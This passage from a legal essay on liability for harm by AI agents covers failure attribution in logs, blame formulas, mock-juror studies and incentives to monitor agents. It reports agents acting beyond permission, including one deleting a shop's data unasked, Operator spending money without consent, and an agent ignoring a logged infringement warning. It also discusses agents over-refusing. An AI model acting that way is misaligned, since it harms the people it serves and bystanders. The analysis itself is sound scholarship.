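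Some published scores are far higher, but mostly on errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but in only 27.1% of a set of natural failures. Planting an error can leave traces. In the text game that Xu and Gao examined, the player's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, without using the content of the reasoning. A forged invoice won't come with such a clue, so the results on natural failures are a better guide for a court.

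A failure may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by AI agents in simulated customer service. They could confirm a step that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent had given up. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often allow several reasonable answers about who was responsible. This is less of a problem for courts than for programmers, because comparative fault already lets a jury divide the blame.

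Pakhomov and Nijkamp object, more basically, that someone reading a finished log can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They would restore the system to an earlier point, change one thing and let it run again. In the school's case, an expert could rerun the payment with a rule that blocks changed bank details. If the money wasn't sent, the school would have good evidence that the missing rule mattered. Courts already take a similar approach to causation when they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault.

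For now, automated attribution is best for showing human investigators where to look. DeFA came within three steps of the error 71.7% of the time, which could save days of reading. Using such results as proof is harder, because federal judges consider a method's known error rate before they let an expert rely on it. Even a perfect method would identify only the AI agent and the step, so lawyers would still have to find out which company controlled that agent and what its employees knew.

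### Cost, secrecy and legal privilege

Storing logs is fairly cheap, even for a company that runs many tasks. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day, each with 150 steps, and keeps 2 kilobytes about each step, or 300 gigabytes a day. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing three years of logs would cost about $6,600 a month.

The main expense is reading the logs. The Who&When experts needed almost half an hour per log. At that rate, reading the logs from one day's million tasks would take about 450,000 hours. Automated methods vary widely in cost. On LongRCA, CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens (fragments of words) per log, while having a model check every step used up to 950,000. Most companies will therefore store nearly everything, have software scan it and ask people to read very little. For legal purposes, the few records that people read matter most, so a company should at least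 record every alert that an employee opened and what the employee decided.

Secrecy is a better reason for caution. The developer's test results included 18 forged invoices that had fooled its AI agent, and forgers could learn from them. The developer could send deployers the failure rate and the recommended precautions without the forgeries. In a lawsuit, the judge can restrict the full results to lawyers and experts. Developers may also withhold an AI agent's raw reasoning from customers to protect their technology. A deployer then can't preserve that reasoning, and a plaintiff has to get it from the developer.

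Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The analyst's note would not be privileged, because the analyst wrote it as part of ordinary work. If the deployer's lawyers interviewed the analyst after the payment, their notes would probably be protected, but the school's lawyers could ask the analyst the same questions.

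Involving a lawyer doesn't always keep a report secret either. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank had commissioned it through its lawyers. The court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

It is harder to predict how courts will treat test results, because Workday has kept its bias-testing data privileged. The developer in the invoice case might wish that its lawyers had commissioned the March tests, to make the results privileged. But a company normally gives up the privilege over a document by sending it to another company, so the developer could not both keep the results secret and use them to prove that it had warned the deployer.

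## Putting numbers on blame: a formula, a causal graph and mock jurors

Even if the tenants in the deposit case obtain every record they need and prove what the developer, the accounting firm and the property manager each knew, the jury must still turn that evidence into percentages. Under comparative fault, moving ten percentage points of blame from one company to another shifts $6,000 of the $60,000 loss, and the law gives jurors little help in choosing the percentages. Researchers have proposed a formula and a diagram to help, and have tested how ordinary people divide blame when an AI system is involved.

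### Responsibility and blame as formulas

Causation in law is usually a yes-or-no question: would the harm have happened without the defendant's act? Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turn it into a matter of degree. They define **responsibility** as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the act to be decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. An act that did not contribute at all has responsibility 0.

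Responsibility ignores what anybody believed. **Blame** brings that in. It is the responsibility a party would have expected to bear, given what it believed before acting. To calculate it, one lists the situations the party thought possible, works out its responsibility in each, and weights each by the probability the party gave it:

blame = sum of (probability of each situation × responsibility in that situation)

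In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but the marksmen don't know who has the live bullets. The one who has them has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. But each marksman believed there was a one in ten chance that his own shot would kill, so each has blame 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks could have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

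In a claim for damages, blame without responsibility is usually not enough, because the defendant must have caused the loss, but courts have made exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not prove who had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. A similar problem could arise if two companies' AI agents were working on the same files and no log showed which agent had deleted one of the files.

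### The deposit case in numbers

In the deposit case, each party's act was necessary, assuming that a person approving payments would have caught the forgery. The money would have stayed in the account if the developer had fixed the weakness, if the accounting firm had kept payment approval on, or if the property manager had kept the deposit account out of the AI agent's reach. For each of them k is 0, so all three have responsibility 1, and the scores don't help divide the loss among them.

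Blame does separate them. Suppose that the developer, having seen its test results, expected a loss like this with probability 0.02. The accounting firm, having read two complaints, put it at 0.30, and the property manager at 0.001. Each party's act would be decisive if the loss happened, so its blame equals the probability it expected. Dividing each figure by the total turns them into shares:

| | Blame | Share | Amount owed | Blame if the firm had not read the complaints | Share | Amount owed |
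|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.02 | 6.2% | $3,738 | 0.02 | 64.5% | $38,710 |
| Accounting firm | 0.30 | 93.5% | $56,075 | 0.01 | 32.3% | $19,355 |
| Property manager | 0.001 | 0.3% | $187 | 0.001 | 3.2% | $1,935 |

The probabilities are invented, and the scaling is an addition to Chockler and Halpern's method, in which blame needn't add up to one. Scaling also hides how much blame there was originally. If all three parties had put the probability of the loss at one in a million, each would owe a third of it, although none had much reason to worry. A court would therefore have to decide who was at fault before using such shares to divide the loss.

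More seriously, the right-hand half of the table shows that measuring blame by actual beliefs rewards ignorance. If nobody at the accounting firm had opened the complaints, and the firm had put the risk at 0.01, its bill would fall by almost $37,000. The developer's bill would rise tenfold, although the developer had done nothing different.

### What a party should have believed

Chockler and Halpern anticipate this with the case of a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that it is dangerous for such people, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame for the death is 0 when calculated from what the doctor actually believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

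This expresses constructive knowledge as a number. If a reasonable accounting firm would have read its complaints, a court should use 0.30 even if nobody opened them, and the firm's share goes back to 93%. For an aiding and abetting claim, however, a court would have to start from what the firm actually believed.

But someone still has to estimate the probability, and two complaints aren't enough to determine it. If the firm has 40 customers and has made 20,000 payments, the complaints came from 5% of its customers but concern only 0.01% of its payments. The firm's lawyers would prefer the second figure because it makes the risk look smaller.

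The blame the formula assigns to the developer depends just as much on how one describes the harm. If the developer has 100 customers like the accounting firm, each with an independent 2% chance of a loss, the chance that at least one suffers a loss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer's blame is then 0.02 for the accounting firm's loss and about 0.87 for a loss to at least one customer. The first description corresponds to specific knowledge and the second to general knowledge, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

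The choice of causal model can change the answer too. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no right model. He sees this as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better, which lawyers argue about anyway. In an example from the earlier paper, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. If the model also includes whose rock hit, her responsibility is 1.

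The same difficulty would arise if the accounting firm proved that the property manager approved every request without reading it. The firm's responsibility is 1/2 in the simpler kind of model, but 1 in a model that also includes the fact that the manager never clicked "approve" on this payment. Under the ordinary legal test, switching off approval did not cause the loss, because the payment would have gone through anyway.

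Chockler and Halpern also consider a case where nobody can tell whether the defendant's act made a difference. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before he falls ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, which suggests damages of $100. The same problem arises if an AI agent pays 30% of forged invoices where a human bookkeeper would have paid 20%. American courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a victim who can show only a one in three chance of this would normally get nothing.

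The measures deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a party had. That is a large omission for negligence, where courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss. The developer's 2% is harder to excuse if an email to its customers would have prevented the theft than if the only way to prevent it was to withdraw a useful product. A jury shouldn't take its percentages from the formula, but an expert witness could use it to show which assumptions a proposed split depends on.

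### A graph of who influenced what

*Operational Agency* proposes a looser method, a diagram called the Operational Agency Graph. It is meant for courts to use after an accident, and it draws on three features of the AI system as stand-ins for the mental states and conduct that the law normally looks for in people:

- **goal-directedness**, meaning what the system was built to pursue, as evidence of its makers' intent;
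- **predictive processing**, meaning the risks that the system could or did predict, as evidence of what they should have foreseen; and
- **safety architecture**, meaning the safeguards they chose, as evidence of how careful they were.

The graph has a node for each person, company and AI system. Arrows, which the paper calls edges, show who influenced whom. Each edge has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight (heavy, moderate or light) based on the three features. An AI system can't bear blame, so its node only helps trace the harm back to the people and companies that shaped it.

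One of the worked cases is a collision in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi's software mistook the accident for a sideways collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The paper gives a heavy weight to the edge from Cruise to its driving software. For safety architecture, it cites designs that Waymo and Mobileye had published, in which a vehicle comes to a safe stop after a collision or failure. For predictive processing, it cites the car's sensors, which had detected the pedestrian and the impact, and Cruise's later investigation and recall of 950 vehicles.

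The comparison with other companies is good evidence of a defective design. The recall is much weaker evidence of foresight, because it shows what Cruise learned from the accident, not what it should have known beforehand. The only key nodes in the analysis are Cruise and its software. A jury dividing the damages would also need a third node for the driver who hit the pedestrian first.

Another part of the foresight test goes too far. *Operational Agency* suggests that a developer who trains a system on data reflecting a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk. Large language models learn from much of the public internet, which mentions almost every risk anybody has thought of, so by this reasoning their developers could hardly call anything unforeseeable. A warning in the system's own log is far better evidence, because it concerns a particular action at a particular time.

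### Who sets the weights

The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, sets the weights with help from documents and expert witnesses. The paper suggests that a single internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one.

These labels don't convert into percentages. In the deposit case, a jury might give the accounting firm a heavy edge, the developer a moderate one and the property manager a light one. That would be consistent with a split of 60%, 35% and 5%, but also with the 93.5%, 6.2% and 0.3% that the formula produced. The graph is useful for checking that nobody has left out a party or a piece of evidence, but less useful for dividing the blame. Its weighted arrows may also make a jury's rough judgement look more exact than it is.

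### The graph after *Cox*

*Operational Agency* is dated 4 March 2026, three weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, and only part of its copyright analysis still holds. In the paper's example, an AI agent starts other agents, which copy protected material while collecting data. The developer had rewarded the main agent above all for gathering data quickly and had made legal compliance a lower priority. The main agent's log contained a warning of probable infringement, but the agent went ahead anyway.

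Those warnings are strong evidence that the developer knew about the infringement, but *Cox* requires intent. A preference for speed shows indifference to copyright more than an intention that customers infringe. The paper's proxy for intent is still useful where the design is more blatant, such as when a developer rewards an AI agent specifically for getting round copyright protections. A publisher could then argue that the service was tailored to infringement. The proxies for foresight and care now add little to a contributory claim, although they remain relevant to claims about negligence and defective products.

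### What mock jurors do when they can't blame the machine

The formula and the graph both assume that an AI system can't bear any blame, but jurors may disagree. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. They recruited these mock jurors, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

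Each participant judged two of four cases, and the victim in each had lost $100,000:

- a scammer used a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped;
- a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-written diet, added the fasting that the friend had suggested, and ended up in hospital;
- an editor uploaded an unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers; and
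- an AI system deleted an electronics shop's data.

The last case comes closest to involving an AI agent. The shop's owner shared a server with a neighbouring restaurant and had ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant's owner gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop. The system found the server full, assumed that order data more than a week old was useless, and deleted it without asking.

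The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages would affect who paid, and divided the fault once more.

In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often in the novel and data-loss cases, where the deployer's product had helped cause the harm, than in the other two. Some thought the system had a degree of independence. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first".

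Three participants gave identical answers in the novel case and then diverged:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Most the victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

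Participant A moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled up the other parties' shares, keeping their proportions the same. Participant C cut the deployer's share and raised the victim's and the user's. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI system to the victim or the user.

How common leakage is depends on where the blame should have gone. If the deployer should take on the AI system's entire share, as A assumed, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, or 73%. If the three parties should keep their original proportions, as B assumed, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The smaller total leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI system.)

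The 73% figure depends on holding a deployer responsible for its AI system as an employer is for an employee. Courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer past the 60% threshold at which the state makes a defendant liable for the whole loss. Whether the same rule applies to an AI system is unsettled, so 27% is the safer figure. Even 27% may be too high. No comparison group reconsidered the cases while still free to blame the AI system, so some participants may have changed their minds simply because they read the cases again.

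### Thresholds that change who pays

In many states, a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change who pays. Under joint and several liability, a deployer with 1% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim can recover. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still uses, a victim with 1% of the fault gets nothing. Other states set these thresholds at about half the fault. A sympathetic juror who knew the rule could shift a few percentage points to get the victim paid.

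Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about one of these thresholds and gave them a calculator that showed the amounts as they typed. Participants who knew of a threshold moved fault across it in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 verdicts given without that knowledge. Knowing about a threshold had no statistically significant effect for any of the four alone. Across all four, it made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

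Some of the changes look strategic. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the deployer had told the user the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. No participant who explained such a change mentioned the rule or the money.

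The researchers conclude that legislatures could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without encouraging jurors to invent fault. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 verdicts. The experiment was a weak test of whether jurors would be tempted to invent fault, because participants did not learn which defendants had money. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a 2012 finding by Best and Donohue that juries in real trials were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where doing so would bar the victims from recovering anything.

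### How far the experiment carries over to a trial

Participants were better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. The researchers grouped parties by whether they had a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. In 84% of comparisons, the party with more of these got at least as much fault as the other. But two parties with the same combination got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Real juries may well agree that the accounting firm deserves more blame than the property manager, but disagree by tens of thousands of dollars about how much more it should pay.

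The participants read one paragraph per case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another for hours or days. The participants had also passed a test on the legal concepts, which 94 other people gave up on, so they were probably better than most jurors at following instructions.

The study treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the ground that they can divide responsibility between themselves by contract. It therefore can't show whether jurors would blame the developer that knew of a weakness or the deployer that switched off the safeguard. Participants also learned that foreseeability depends on what a reasonable observer could foresee, regardless of what the parties knew, so the results don't show how much a jury would add to the accounting firm's share for having read two complaints. Researchers could test that by repeating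 the data-loss case and telling half the participants that the deployer had already seen its AI system delete another customer's files.

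## How each rule affects the incentive to watch an agent

If a jury blames the accounting firm more because it read two complaints, the firm has a reason not to read the next one. Reading alerts, testing an AI agent before release and searching old logs can all prevent harm, but they also produce evidence of what the company knew. The liability rule largely determines whether these checks raise or lower a company's expected costs.

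### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of containing a fault that will cost a stranger $1,000 unless somebody fixes it. Monitoring costs the company $10 and finds 80% of faults, and a fix costs $20. Without monitoring, the expected loss is 5% of $1,000, or $50. With monitoring, the total expected cost is:

$10 for monitoring + $0.80 for fixes (4% × $20) + $10 for missed faults (1% × $1,000) = $20.80

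Monitoring therefore saves $29.20 overall. But the company considers only the costs that it has to pay itself:

| Liability rule | Bill if it doesn't look | Bill if it looks | Does it look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, as in *Cox* | $0 | $10 | No |
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $10.80 | No |
| Negligence | $50 × the chance of proving that it failed to look | $10.80 | Only if that chance exceeds about 22% |
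| Strict liability | $50 | $20.80 | Yes |

Under an actual-knowledge rule, a company that monitors its agent pays for the monitoring and the fixes, whereas a company that doesn't monitor pays nothing and leaves the loss with the stranger its agent harms. The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't change this for a company that puts the chance of a fault at 5%, because the doctrine requires a belief that a fault is highly probable. Under a rule that requires intent, monitoring costs the company slightly less than under an actual-knowledge rule, because the company can find a fault and leave it unfixed without becoming liable.

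The negligence row assumes that reasonable care includes monitoring, so a company that monitors owes nothing for the faults it misses. A company that doesn't monitor saves $10.80 but risks $50, so it will start only if victims have at least a 21.6% chance of proving that it didn't monitor. The chance is probably well above that if a log would show that nobody opened the alerts, but it may be lower if the only evidence is what employees remember.

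Even under strict liability, the company in the example will monitor only if at least 27% of victims make it pay. The table assumes that every victim sues, but many losses are too small for that. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and hardly anyone would sue over that amount. Still, the threshold should be easier to reach than the one for negligence, because victims don't have to find out what happened inside the company.

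The company also has more reason to stay ignorant of a fault when the fix is expensive. If it can remove the fault only by withdrawing a product, at a cost of $500 rather than $20, monitoring costs it $30 under the actual-knowledge rule, and the threshold for negligence rises to 60%. Monitoring is still worthwhile overall, because it reduces the total cost from $50 to $40.

### Shavell's theory

Shavell worked out the general theory in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), he showed that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. A company that pays for every loss gains as much from preventing one as society does. In the example, looking is worth $29.20 to both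 the company and society.

Under negligence, the incentive to watch an agent depends on whether courts judge only the precautions a company took or also its decision not to find out more. Shavell and another economist, Louis Kaplow, argued that negligence can even give companies too much incentive to gather information, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. If victims could always prove a failure to look, looking would save the company $39.20. That is $10 more than it saves society, because victims still bear the $10 loss from faults that looking misses.

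The opposite problem seems more likely for AI companies. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that if liability requires recklessness or a more blameworthy state of mind, developers might avoid investigating what their models output, or why.

### Prodigy and the origin of Section 230

In 1995, a New York judge adopted a rule that penalised monitoring more heavily than any rule in the table. The defendant, Prodigy, was an online service with at least two million subscribers that advertised itself as suitable for families. It used software to screen messages for offensive language and appointed volunteers and contractors, called Board Leaders, who could delete posts. An anonymous user of its financial message board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for defamation.

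Under defamation law, a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knows about the defamatory material, while a publisher can be liable without knowing. A court had already treated CompuServe, an online service with little control over its content, as a distributor. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the judge held that its rival Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to exercise editorial control. Monitoring its content had moved Prodigy from an actual-knowledge rule to something close to strict liability. In the worked example, the same change would raise a company's bill from $0 to $20.80.

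The judge expected customers to make up the difference, since families would pay for a cleaner service. That could work when monitoring protects the customers themselves, but subscribers had little reason to pay to protect a brokerage's reputation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) makes a similar point about AI. Dissatisfied users can put pressure on a company by switching to a competitor, but injured people who were never its customers can't.

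Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Congress passed it partly so that the law would no longer discourage services from screening content.

A year later, Wilkinson (1997), in the appeals court decision *Zeran v. America Online*, held that Section 230 barred Kenneth Zeran's claim even though he had notified the company of the harmful content. Somebody had posted advertisements on America Online that listed Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had nothing to do with them, but he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained repeatedly, and new advertisements kept appearing. The judge reasoned that if notice created liability, services would stop investigating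 their own content, because investigating would give them notice more often.

The reasoning matches the actual-knowledge row of the table, but immunity is an incomplete remedy. The company owes victims nothing whether it looks or not, so it still saves $10 by not looking. Critics also thought the court had read the statute too broadly. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* calls it ironic to find a broad aim of promoting free speech in a law meant to encourage screening.

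Section 230 is a poor fit for most harm by AI agents because an unauthorised payment, for example, isn't information that somebody else provided. The Prodigy case shows that a judge's rule can penalise monitoring, but it is weak evidence of how companies react to such a rule. Congress changed the law within nine months, and Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit after Prodigy apologised, according to headlines collected by the Digital Media Law Project.

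### Unread patents and self-reported violations

Patent law provides better evidence of how people behave. An American company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it has never heard of the patent. If the infringement was wilful, which generally requires knowledge of the patent, a judge can triple the damages. Lawyers have therefore often told engineers not to read other people's patents. At Federal Trade Commission hearings in 2002, some participants said this was why they didn't read competitors' patents. Their testimony is about motives and doesn't measure how common the practice was.

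Patent law suggests a weakness in strict liability. Patent owners didn't need to prove knowledge to win ordinary damages, but the extra penalty for knowledge still discouraged people from reading patents. Trahan's CLAIM Act could have a similar effect if juries added punitive damages whenever a developer had known of a fault. The extra penalty would do little harm if every warning were clear and every fix cheap, because the company would make the fix. But monitoring an AI agent may produce thousands of ambiguous alerts, and after an accident any of them could look like a warning that the company ignored. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have a much weaker case if OpenAI had never reviewed the shooter's account.

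To encourage companies to monitor themselves, the US Environmental Protection Agency has since 1995 reduced fines for those that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found that the self-reported violations were typically minor. They concerned paperwork more often, and emissions less often, than violations in ordinary enforcement cases. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

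Leniency therefore seems to work best when a company already fears getting caught. In the study of minor violations, however, companies may have hidden serious violations or had few to report.

### Making it expensive not to look

One remedy is a legal duty to monitor. In 1928, the crews of two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, although carrying a radio was not yet standard practice. *Operational Agency* argues that when safety logs are available, there is similarly a duty to act on them. It also cites the rule that the law treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

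A duty that arises only when logs exist would give companies a reason not to keep any. The tug owner couldn't avoid blame by not having a radio, because the lack of a radio was the fault. A duty to monitor an AI agent should likewise require companies to keep logs and read them.

Courts would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Weil expects them to ask a narrow question, such as whether a company used well-established safety practices, and not whether it should have built the system at all. He compares this to a crash involving a large SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough.

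Some rules, like those in the EU's Product Liability Directive, let a court presume facts against a company when records are missing. Under negligence, these presumptions raise the chance that a company will pay damages for failing to watch its agent. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes going further by making the company prove both that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. A company with no records would then nearly always lose.

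This could be unfair to a small company that was careful but kept poor records. It could also encourage companies to keep complete logs that nobody reads. A court should therefore give little credit for a complete log of the AI agent's actions unless the company can show that a person, or at least working software, was checking the log.

Strict liability avoids most of these arguments, because the company decides how much monitoring is worthwhile and pays if it is wrong. The main objection is that the company may respond by making the product less useful. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* suggests that developers who can't predict what an AI will say about people might build systems that only praise people or don't discuss them. A similarly cautious AI agent would refuse any task that could affect a stranger, including paying an invoice. Some refusals would be sensible, but a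 developer that bears all the losses and receives only part of the benefit may make its agent refuse too much.

### Finding harm that has already happened

The worked example concerns monitoring that can prevent an accident, but strict liability weakens the incentive to search for accidents that have already happened. Suppose a company could check its old logs and learn that its AI agent had cost somebody $1,000. If the victim has a 10% chance of finding out without being told, the company's expected bill is $100 if it stays silent and $1,000 if it tells the victim, so it would save money by never checking. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed intrusions that they found in their own records, so companies clearly consider more than their legal bills, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

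*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper proposes compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. American pilots who break a rule by accident can generally avoid a penalty if they report it to NASA within ten days.

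An anonymous report helps engineers learn from an accident but leaves the victim uninformed. A stronger incentive, which Haykel calls the "carrot", would be immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept audits and disclose the findings, but victims would then lose their claims. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, in which a fund would pay victims without anyone having to prove blame. Companies would have one less reason to hide evidence, but if they all paid the same amount into the fund, they would also have much less financial reason to prevent accidents.

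It seems better to waive fines and punitive damages, but not compensation, for companies that report promptly. Even then, the company in the example saves $900 on average by staying silent. For reporting to cost less than silence, a company caught concealing the loss would have to pay more than $10,000, because only one in ten would be caught.

A duty to disclose can also discourage companies from investigating risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares companies that must publish whatever they learn about their products with companies that may withhold it. A company that can withhold bad results has more to gain from testing, so it tests more. This also holds under negligence, and either policy can be better for society. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers know they will be compensated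 whatever the risk.

That result applies when the customers are also the potential victims. The tenants in the deposit case never bought the AI agent, so publishing its test results would affect the developer mainly by helping the tenants sue. The concern about testing remains, and it applies to the Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies disclose incidents immediately. Unless companies must also look for incidents, the demand puts the greatest burden on the companies that look most carefully.

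### Insurers as monitors

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to monitor an agent. Suppose the company in the worked example is strictly liable and buys full cover at a flat premium of $50. Monitoring would cost it $10.80 and save it nothing. But if the insurer can verify the monitoring and cuts the premium to $10 to match the expected loss from missed faults, the company saves $40 by spending $10.80.

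Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, want insurance policies to require logs of inputs, outputs and near misses. After an accident, the insurer could compare what the company did with what it had promised to do. Insurers have sometimes improved safety in the past. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the dangers of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project used pooled medical malpractice claims to develop safer practices, which contributed to a sharp fall in deaths.

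Most insurance for AI agents currently works more like the flat premium. Trout and colleagues explain that the risk falls mainly under "silent coverage", general policies that insurers wrote without considering or pricing it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses altogether. More than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so one fault could produce claims from many customers at once.

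Another difficulty with charging by risk is that it can discourage companies from testing their AI agents. An untested company can buy cover at the average price, while one that tests may learn that it belongs in the expensive group. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can give information a negative value for a risk-averse company under both strict liability and negligence. An insurer could avoid the problem by requiring the same tests from every applicant. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification, which would also prevent untested companies from going without cover.

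### Losses too large to pay

Because a company can lose no more than it owns, strict liability may not give it enough reason to monitor an agent, even when the sums are small. In the worked example, a strictly liable company with less than $270 in assets would not pay for monitoring, because bankruptcy would limit its losses.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed the punitive damages described earlier, which a court would add after a small accident that exposed the risk of a larger one. A company could respond by preventing only the small accidents that trigger the damages. For instance, it might stop its AI agent from attempting minor thefts without making it any less likely to attempt a major one. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore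 base the award heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability works less well for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning.

Punitive damages also conflict with protection for reporting. In the earlier example, a $5 million accident led to another $100 million in punitive damages. A company that found such an accident in its own logs could save 21 times as much by hiding it as it could under ordinary compensation. A court could reduce the award for a company that came forward, but then the company would no longer expect to pay for the full risk. For dangers on this scale, compulsory outside testing is probably a safer way to find faults than any rule that relies on companies to reveal their own near misses.

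### When the user or deployer pays

So far, the company that pays for the loss has also been the one that can look for the fault. If only the developer can find the fault but the law makes the deployer pay for the loss, the developer pays $0 if it doesn't look and $10.80 if it does, just as under an actual-knowledge rule.

The deployer could pay the developer to monitor, since that would reduce the deployer's expected loss from $50 to $10. This is harder if 100 deployers share the loss, because each would save only 40 cents and could benefit without paying if the other 99 paid. Darapaneni and colleagues apply Shavell's work to AI agents and conclude that if several parties can reduce a risk, any party without liability has an incentive to do too little. In their example, the human who approves an AI agent's last step takes the blame for an error, while the designer of the memory system that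 caused it does not.

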